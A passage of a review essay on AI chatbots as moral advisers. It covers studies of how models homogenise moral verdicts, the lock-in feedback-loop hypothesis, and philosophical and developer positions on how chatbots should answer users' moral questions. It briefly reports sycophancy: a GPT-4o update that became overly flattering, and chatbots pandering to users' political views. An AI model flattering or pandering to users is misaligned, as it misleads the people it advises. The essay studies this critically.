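Two models with a low alpha can also give users mostly the same verdicts. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each cleared the poster in about 87% of cases. Two models that clear nearly everyone will often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement. By a rough calculation, their alpha of 0.33 means they gave the same verdict on about 85% of posts.

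Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones look more alike, at least on questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the value priorities of ten models and 47 people. The models' scores correlated with each other at 0.85 to 1.0, while people varied widely. The models' average also correlated with the human average at 0.91. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models cluster tightly, but at the edge of the human range, near people with optimistic, open-minded profiles. So it isn't settled whether models resemble the average person or one particular type.

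Models agree more on questionnaires than on AITA posts, perhaps because two models can rank honesty and care in the same order and still disagree about a particular quarrel. Agreement on the posts also depends on the instructions given to the models, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the instructions changes many verdicts.

Models show signs of moving in a common direction. Kirgis found that almost every provider's more capable models gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty, than a sample of Americans did. The providers still differed from one another.

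Switching languages doesn't seem to restore much variety. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), verdicts differed between languages, but the reasoning was largely similar and focused on outcomes in most languages. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's answers in several languages with international values surveys. The answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

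### Models match people where people agree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, published in March 2026, compares models with the whole spread of human opinion instead of just the winning verdict. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset began with 22,451 AITA posts from late 2024. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's jargon, then kept only the 7.2% that the model failed to identify as forum posts in all three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each.

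They asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap between people and a model is

Δ = |share of people who find the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|.

If 60% of commenters accept the act and the model accepts it in 95% of its answers, the gap is 35 percentage points.

The gap between the GPT models and people averaged about 25 points. Models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the GPT models' gap was about 34 points in the most divided cases. In those cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the act was acceptable.

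Much of this pattern arises because models repeat one answer. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The gap in divided cases therefore shows that models' answers don't reflect how divided people are, not that models judge hard cases badly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in dilemmas about driverless cars, where larger models favored the same choices as people overall but made them almost every time.

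Earlier models may have been less decisive. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), most of the 28 models tested were highly uncertain about ambiguous cases, though the study used different scenarios and a different measure.

Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the average gap to 22 points, but the best single model already had a gap of 23. If models disagreed with each other the way people do, pooling should have helped much more. Asking several chatbots about the Saturday promise is therefore probably a poor substitute for asking several friends.

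One weakness is that people judged the original posts while the models judged retellings. Retelling a story can change a model's verdict, so the retellings may account for some of the gap, but they wouldn't easily explain why the models' answers varied so little.

### The same few values

The researchers also compared the reasons given for the verdicts. They used software to extract 3,783 different descriptions of values, which they grouped into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's.

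Nine of those ten values were on both lists, so the models mostly drew on the same popular values as people but relied on them more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

The researchers measured variety with normalised entropy, which in its usual form is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *n*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that go to value *i* and *n* is the number of values. It is 0 if every reason cites the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, and the difference was larger in divided cases.

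Comparing a crowd with one model is the right way to assess homogenisation, even though an individual commenter might also rely on a few values, because many users now consult the same model when they might have asked different people. A stronger objection is that the comments and the models' answers differ in style. The models had instructions to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and be concise, while commenters could joke, digress and tell stories, which may have spread their reasons over more values.

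Different models may also favour the same values. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, each with two options. All three models favoured options based on exploration and growth over those based on benevolence and connection. The scores cover only the models' choices, so people might have the same preference.

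### Giving the model a different set of values each time

The remedy proposed in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* is Dynamic Moral Profiling, which varies the values in the prompt:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons. These shares form a base distribution, *G*₀.
2. For each topic, estimate a distribution *G*_topic ~ Dirichlet(α*G*₀). A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of shares that add up to 1, and α controls how close they stay to *G*₀. The researchers set α to 10, which lets topics differ moderately.
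3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's distribution as there were human judgments. Each profile gives weights to values.
4. Put each profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge by it.

In the Saturday promise example, the model would probably recommend helping the friend if the profile gave most weight to loyalty, but it might recommend taking the shift if the profile favoured autonomy and prosperity.

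The average gap between models and people fell from 22 points to 8, which the researchers calculated as a 64.3% improvement. In the most divided cases, it fell from 31 points to 5. Value diversity, measured by entropy, rose 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, about halfway to the human level. Profiles based on the six moral foundations brought no improvement, perhaps because those categories are too broad.

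The gains may be smaller on new material, because the researchers built the profiles from people's reasons about the same collection of dilemmas they used in the test. The researchers also acknowledge that the method produces variety across many answers, while a user usually reads only one. Two people with the same problem could get opposite advice because of a random draw, and neither would know that the other answer was possible.

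### Chatbots and a forum that says "leave"

Researchers can also look for sameness by comparing models with a community that has strong norms of its own. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared four models' advice with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. The table shows the leave ratio, which measures how far the wording favours leaving a partner over staying.

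| Source of advice | All posts | Posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The gap in points is larger where the forum is more certain, and van Nuenen concludes that the models hold back however clear the case is. But the models' average was about half the forum's ratio in both columns, so the models favoured leaving more when the forum did. Selecting posts because commenters favoured leaving also raises the commenters' figure.

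A separate check supports the conclusion better. On the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them classified the problem as harmful, so the classification made surprisingly little difference to their advice.

A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that models match people best where people agree. Models give verdicts on the Moral Dilemma Dataset but advice on the relationship posts. A model's verdict can be that a controlling partner is in the wrong, while its advice is still to try couples counselling.

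The models also used therapeutic language on nearly every topic, while forum members used it mainly on emotional ones. On a post about sharing rent with a higher-earning partner, the top comment suggested splitting it by income, while a model's reply mentioned honouring "your own boundaries around financial security". The models' differences from the forum partly reflect a default style, not an inability to write differently. When the prompt asked for a reply like a forum member's, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%.

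The forum isn't a good example of moral variety either. Its voters favor blunt, confident advice, and van Nuenen treats it as a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good advice. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of this forum replaces one prevailing style of advice with another. Moral variety is at greater risk if people start asking the same few models instead of parents, priests, colleagues and forums with different norms.

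### When does influence reduce variety?

Influence can make views more alike, further apart or neither. Suppose people rate how wrong it is to break the Saturday promise on a scale from 0 to 100. If each chat moves a user a tenth of the way from their view *x* to one shared view *c*, the new view is

*x*′ = 0.9*x* + 0.1*c*.

If three people start at 20, 50 and 80 and each moves 10% of the way towards a shared view of 70, they end up at 25, 52 and 79. The difference between any two of them shrinks to 90% of its former size, so the variance, which depends on squared differences, falls to 81% (0.9²) of its former value.

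If the chatbot instead reinforces what makes each person unusual, and moves them a tenth further from the average *m*, then

*x*′ = *m* + 1.1(*x* − *m*),

and the variance rises to 1.1² = 121%. The same three people end up at 17, 50 and 83. If the chatbot simply adds five points to everyone's rating, the average changes but the variance doesn't.

A shift in people's average view doesn't show that their views converged. When Lyu and colleagues had people discuss dilemmas with a duty-based chatbot, the average duty score rose, but its standard deviation hardly changed, from 0.87 to 0.84, and was 0.94 two weeks later. With the consequence-based chatbot, the standard deviation of the consequence scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95, and was 1.05 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to push ratings towards the middle of the scale, so their study can't show how an ordinary chatbot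 would affect the spread of ratings.

### A direct test of convergence

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether ordinary chatbots make people's moral views more alike. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

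After the chats, people gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which involved no AI.

But people's value rankings didn't become more alike. Right after the chats, their rankings varied slightly more than the readers' did, after adjusting for differences at the start. The written advice didn't converge either. People borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, which differed from one another.

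By the last dilemma, chatbot users varied less, relative to the readers, in how strongly they put some values above others, but not in which values they put first. This is hard to call moral agreement, and part of the difference arose because the readers' profiles had become more varied.

The study could have missed a real convergence. If views follow a bell curve, a simple comparison needs about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% fall in variance, and this experiment had 50. The comparison group also read AI-written text, which was the same for everyone with the same dilemma. If reading an AI's considerations makes people's views more alike, that group would have been affected too.

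### The feedback loop

A small effect in one conversation could matter more if models learn from the people they influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can fix a population's beliefs in place. In their account, a model learns people's views from data and repeats them to users, who become more confident in them. The next model then learns from those users.

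In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults the AI, which combines everyone's views. The AI gives each person's view the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view the weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own.

The trouble comes from double counting. A person's own opinion returns to them through the AI, and they treat it as independent evidence. After each round trip, the confidence that people passed to the AI comes back multiplied by

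(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so each round trip counts the old evidence four times.

With millions of users, the threshold would be easy to cross if the weights stayed the same as the group grew, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as groups get larger. If the AI averages its users, for example, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the number reduces to λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The people in the model also never talk to each other, and the model assumes there is a true value for them to find, which is doubtful for many moral disputes.

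The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1-Nano, that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This illustrates how the loop could work, but real people have other sources and are more stubborn than these copies of one model, which were told how far to trust the authority.

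### What the WildChat data measure

The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Software extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

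To measure diversity, the researchers take pairs of concepts and find the smallest branch that contains both. In a tree of a million concepts, if that branch typically holds 1,000, the diversity score is

(log 1,000,000 − log 1,000) / log 1,000,000 = 0.5.

The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The results only partly support the hypothesis. Over time, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend bent suddenly downwards at all three of the website's switches to an updated model that the researchers could test. They looked for sudden changes because most other influences change gradually. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six versions of the measure, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they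 don't know why the drops occurred.

Even a clear drop would not show that moral beliefs had converged, because the score measures what people write about, not what they think of it. If everyone asked about abortion, with half in favour and half against, their messages would contain nearly identical concepts even though their moral disagreement was as large as possible. Diversity could also fall because more users were doing the same kind of homework. Testing the hypothesis for moral views would require recording each user's stance on the same questions over time.

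### How both could happen at once

Chatbots that adapt to each user could work against convergence, because they don't pull everyone towards the same view. In *AI Pandering*, chatbots moved towards the user's initial political view in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The users were simulated by AI, so the study doesn't show how people respond. In experiments with real people, a chatbot's agreement has sometimes, but not always, made their views more extreme.

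Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one echo chamber shared by everyone with a separate one for each user. That might preserve the variety of moral views across a population while making each person less likely to reconsider their own.

The two effects could also cancel out. If a shared lean shrinks the differences between users' views by a tenth and agreement then widens them by a tenth, the variance would be (0.9 × 1.1)² ≈ 98% of its original level. A survey would show almost no change in the spread, even though the chats had influenced everyone.

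People could also become more like their own side while the sides move apart. For example, two equally large groups might have average ratings of 30 and 70, with a variance of 100 within each group. The variance between the groups is 20² = 400, so the total is 500. If chats pull each person a tenth of the way towards their own group's average, the variance within each group falls to 81. If the averages also move apart to 28 and 72, the variance between the groups rises to 22² = 484. The total is then 565, so views vary more across the population even though they vary less within each group.

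Finally, people's moral verdicts could grow further apart even as their reasons become more alike. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that taking the Saturday shift is a healthy boundary, and tells the friend that refusing to be let down again is also a healthy boundary. The two would disagree more about the promise but defend themselves in the same words. A study would have to ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts to detect this.

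## How should a chatbot respond to a user's moral stance?

A chatbot that gives everyone the same moral advice may make people's views more alike, while one that agrees with each user can leave both sides of a quarrel convinced they are right. Philosophers proposed ways to avoid these problems years before ChatGPT. A chatbot could apply the user's own values, question the user without giving a verdict, present the range of reasonable views, or state its own view. Developers' published rules mix all four approaches.

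### Apply the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment might throw a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it's made of or where the rubbish goes. Their proposed advisor would take the user's principles as input, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. If users couldn't state their principles, it would ask what they thought was right in various situations and infer rules from their answers.

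The design adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer, but the advisor's answer about what a user ought to do depends on that user's principles.

The main attraction is that users still decide what matters to them and get help with things people do badly, such as collecting facts and applying a principle consistently. The mountain-rescue volunteer might need only a reminder that the standard they set for their team also applies to the Saturday promise.

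But the advisor would also help users follow bad principles, even a psychopath's. Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", set with the help of moral experts, to stop it from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would make it unreliable in rare cases, such as when stealing would save someone from starvation. Filters like these block serious crimes but not ordinary moral mistakes, so a user who sincerely believes that promises to friends don't count would still get well-researched advice on breaking them.

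Users might become harder to correct if a chatbot endorses their moral views. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) point out that people are often reluctant to change their values, and expect them to be even more reluctant once a machine they consider reliable has endorsed their decision. Giubilini and Savulescu think an AI moral advisor could have the opposite effect, because its answers would sometimes be unwelcome. A utilitarian told to give away most of their income might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much.

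That reply depends on the advisor giving unwelcome answers. The imagined program was dispassionate and always gave the same advice for the same principles and facts. Today's chatbots tend to agree with users more after reading a profile of them, so they may stretch a user's principles to fit the answer the user wants.

### Ask questions and leave the verdict to the user

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates. The user suggests a solution, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would check the user's facts, point out vague concepts and faulty logic, and describe how ethicists have debated the issue. It could also warn users that hunger or lack of sleep may be affecting their judgment. In the Saturday case, it might ask whether the friend has anyone else who can help, and whether the user would accept the same excuse from the friend.

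The aim is to make people better at moral reasoning, whereas someone whose artificial moral advisor broke down might decide no better than before they had it. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI can improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. The experiments by Landes and colleagues give some support to the worry about ready-made verdicts, since advice without reasons influenced people about as much as advice with sensible reasons.

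However, the chatbot's choice of questions also steers the user. "How would you feel if your friend did this to you?" and "When did you last put yourself first?" both leave the verdict open, but the first favors the friend's interests and the second favors the user's.

Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values or theories, but some of their criteria aren't neutral. The assistant would draw on ethics experts for the meaning of contested concepts such as "person". It would also tell users when their views were far from common sense or the law, which would have put pressure on early opponents of slavery. And if a user appealed to happiness in one case and respect in another, it would ask for a higher principle to reconcile them. Some philosophers think there is no such principle, so asking for one already favours a particular view of ethics.

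A chatbot can also influence users' values without giving a verdict. Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots that weren't Socratic assistants but were instructed not to recommend anything. The chatbots still briefly shifted people's values towards personal interests.

### What happened when an AI argued back

A chatbot can also challenge people by disagreeing with them. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 university students spent ten minutes in groups of three discussing how to program a driverless car that must sacrifice either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The students could choose to save the passenger, save the pedestrians or leave it to chance. In some groups, the third member was secretly GPT-5, instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

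The table covers only what the human members wrote. The last column shows the average share of a person's claims that came with a reason or a qualification such as "in some cases".

| Group | People | Words about care | Claims with reasons or qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 93 | 7.84% | 76% |
| Two people and a supportive AI | 58 | 7.25% | 86% |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 66 | 8.25% | 77% |

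Jin and colleagues conclude that the contrarian AI drew out somewhat broader moral language. But the main difference was more talk about care, which adds little breadth because care was already by far the most common moral concern in every group. Their analysis of which ideas appeared close together supports the claim better, because people who used the contrarian AI connected their reasoned claims to a wider set of moral concerns.

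Only the supportive AI significantly improved the reasoning score, which is evidence against the view that a chatbot must challenge people to make them think. Neither AI had much effect on the final choices, which rarely changed.

The AI groups contained two people instead of three, so group size might explain part of their difference from the all-human groups. Only about a quarter of participants detected the AI, and people may respond differently to objections they know come from a chatbot. Participants also had no personal stake in the driverless car, unlike someone defending their own behaviour.

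### Present the range of reasonable views

A chatbot that aims for Overton pluralism shows users that other people see the matter differently, without having to settle the question itself. *AI moral enhancement* proposes several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. A user could then hear what, say, a Stoic and a Confucian would make of the Saturday promise. The proposal is meant to preserve pluralism and keep users from handing their moral thinking to a machine.

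Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. If the test were popularity, defences of slavery would have counted as reasonable for much of history. If experts decide, they gain the power that the design was supposed to distribute. The proposal for separate traditions has the same problem, because someone must choose the traditions and the texts that represent them.

Presenting a range of views can also be unhelpful. A user with ten minutes to accept the shift may already know the arguments on both sides and want help weighing them. A user looking for permission can pick a view that supports what they want to do.

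The available evidence covers chatbots' replies more than their effects on users. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two opposing perspectives, it accepted the user's framing less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether readers took the second perspective seriously.

### Hold a view and say so

Questions and lists of perspectives can both contain a hidden bias, so it may be more honest for a chatbot to state its view. Users can then argue with it or discount it. A stable view also protects people outside the conversation. For example, if the chatbot thinks a user should keep their Saturday promise to a friend unless the friend agrees to release them, it should say so whether the user or the friend is asking.

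A stable view doesn't have to be a rigid one, since the chatbot can still change its advice when it learns new facts.

A popular chatbot that gives moral opinions raises more concern than an opinionated relative because it reaches millions of people. Lara and Deckers raise related objections to machines that would make people's moral decisions for them. People disagree about which ethical theory such a machine should follow, and one built on nineteenth-century values could have held back progress on slavery and women's rights. People might also lose the skill of moral reasoning through lack of practice. These objections are weaker against a chatbot that only offers an opinion, but they still partly apply if users tend to defer to it.

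Few people have a say in what moral opinion a chatbot expresses. Ziems and colleagues note that managers or clients, rather than the workers who label training data, often choose which values to prioritise. Companies can consult outsiders, as Anthropic did for the document that sets out Claude's values. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that two of the document's fifteen named outside reviewers were Catholic clergy. Outside reviewers may catch blind spots, but consulting them doesn't give users a say.

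### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec now centres on five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

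*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages most relevant to moral advice. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which counts against flattery, and one that privately decides what a user "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. This approach is close to the Socratic assistant, though the passage's mention of the user's "deeper commitments" is closer to applying the user's own values.

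The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), treated most questions about what people ought to do as matters of perspective. It told the model to describe the significant views fairly, but to say clearly that obvious violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. This approach mostly resembles presenting the range of views, but the model also holds a few fixed views of its own. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also expressed reluctance to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

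Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) dates from January 2026. The company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses, as Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports. Its rules on these topics draw on all four positions:

- On contested questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, which resembles presenting the range of views. If asked, it may decline to share its view while admitting that it has one.
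- Claude shouldn't flatter users, and should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". This is closest to holding a view and saying so.
- Claude should support independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, as a Socratic assistant would.
- Claude should help people on their own terms, which resembles applying the user's own values.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. But the two documents' guidance on everyday moral advice is much the same: a chatbot should be candid, avoid flattery and be slow to take sides on contested issues.

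Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to be "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*). Two months later, an update made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that the Model Spec discouraged this behaviour but training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged it.

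The rules also leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example seems to have this problem, since almost any adviser would suggest waiting.

### Two harder cases

Suppose a Catholic user wants to live by the Church's teaching and asks whether they may attend their divorced brother's second wedding. Another user has hidden an £8,000 debt from their partner and wants the chatbot to agree that the partner is happier not knowing. The table shows how a chatbot following each position might respond to them.

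| Position | The wedding | The hidden debt |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the user's values | Explains what the teaching implies and what it leaves to conscience | Urges disclosure if the user values honesty, but may support secrecy if they care more about keeping the peace |
| Ask questions | Asks what the user thinks attending would express | Asks whether the user would want to know in the partner's place |
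| Present the range | Describes the different answers that Catholic advisers give | May include secrecy, if enough people find it acceptable |
| State a view | Explains the teaching and keeps any opinion of its own separate | Says the partner should know and offers help with telling them |

The positions mostly agree about the wedding. The user has chosen a way of life and wants help following it. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a Catholic version of their advisor for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what their principles require. The other positions allow this too, because explaining a teaching to a believer doesn't mean endorsing it, a point Anthropic makes in its constitution.

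The Socratic assistant fits this case less well, because it is meant to make users examine their values and this user didn't ask whether their faith is justified. A chatbot that presents a range of views should probably keep to Catholic ones unless the user wants others. The positions would differ more if the user asked whether to cut off a daughter who had left the Church, because following the rule as the user understands it could seriously hurt someone else.

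The hidden debt is a harder case because the partner is affected but isn't in the conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share their advisor with a partner, so that it takes both people's values into account. This would work well for choosing a restaurant, but someone hiding a debt is unlikely to agree to it. Filters against killing and stealing wouldn't catch the deception. A filter against helping people deceive others might, but the developer would then be building in a moral view, which would make the advisor more like a chatbot with its own opinions.

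A fixed rule against deceiving partners would sometimes be dangerous. If the user borrowed the money to prepare to leave a violent partner, secrecy may be keeping the user safe. Before approving or criticising, a chatbot following any of the four positions should therefore ask why the user is hiding the debt and what would happen if the partner found out.

### Where the positions agree and part

All four positions allow a chatbot to adapt its tone, explain things in terms the user understands and consider relevant facts about their life. None of them justifies changing its verdict just because the user wants approval. Even the artificial moral advisor is supposed to follow the user's principles rather than their wishes, so it would tell a user who values honesty to reveal the debt.

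The approaches differ more on moral reframing. It suits an advisor that applies the user's values. A chatbot with its own view could also use it, as long as it doesn't pretend to hold that view because of the user's values. Lara and Deckers would probably object, since a chatbot that uses reframing relies on the user's existing values without examining whether they are good.

The deepest disagreement is over whether two users with the same facts but different values should get different verdicts. A chatbot can partly avoid the choice by applying the user's values and then giving its own view. For example, it might say, "By your own standards, keeping the peace comes first, so you might say nothing. I think your partner has a right to know." But people who worry about one company's opinions reaching millions would leave out the chatbot's view unless the user asked for it, while people who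 worry about the partner would insist on including it.
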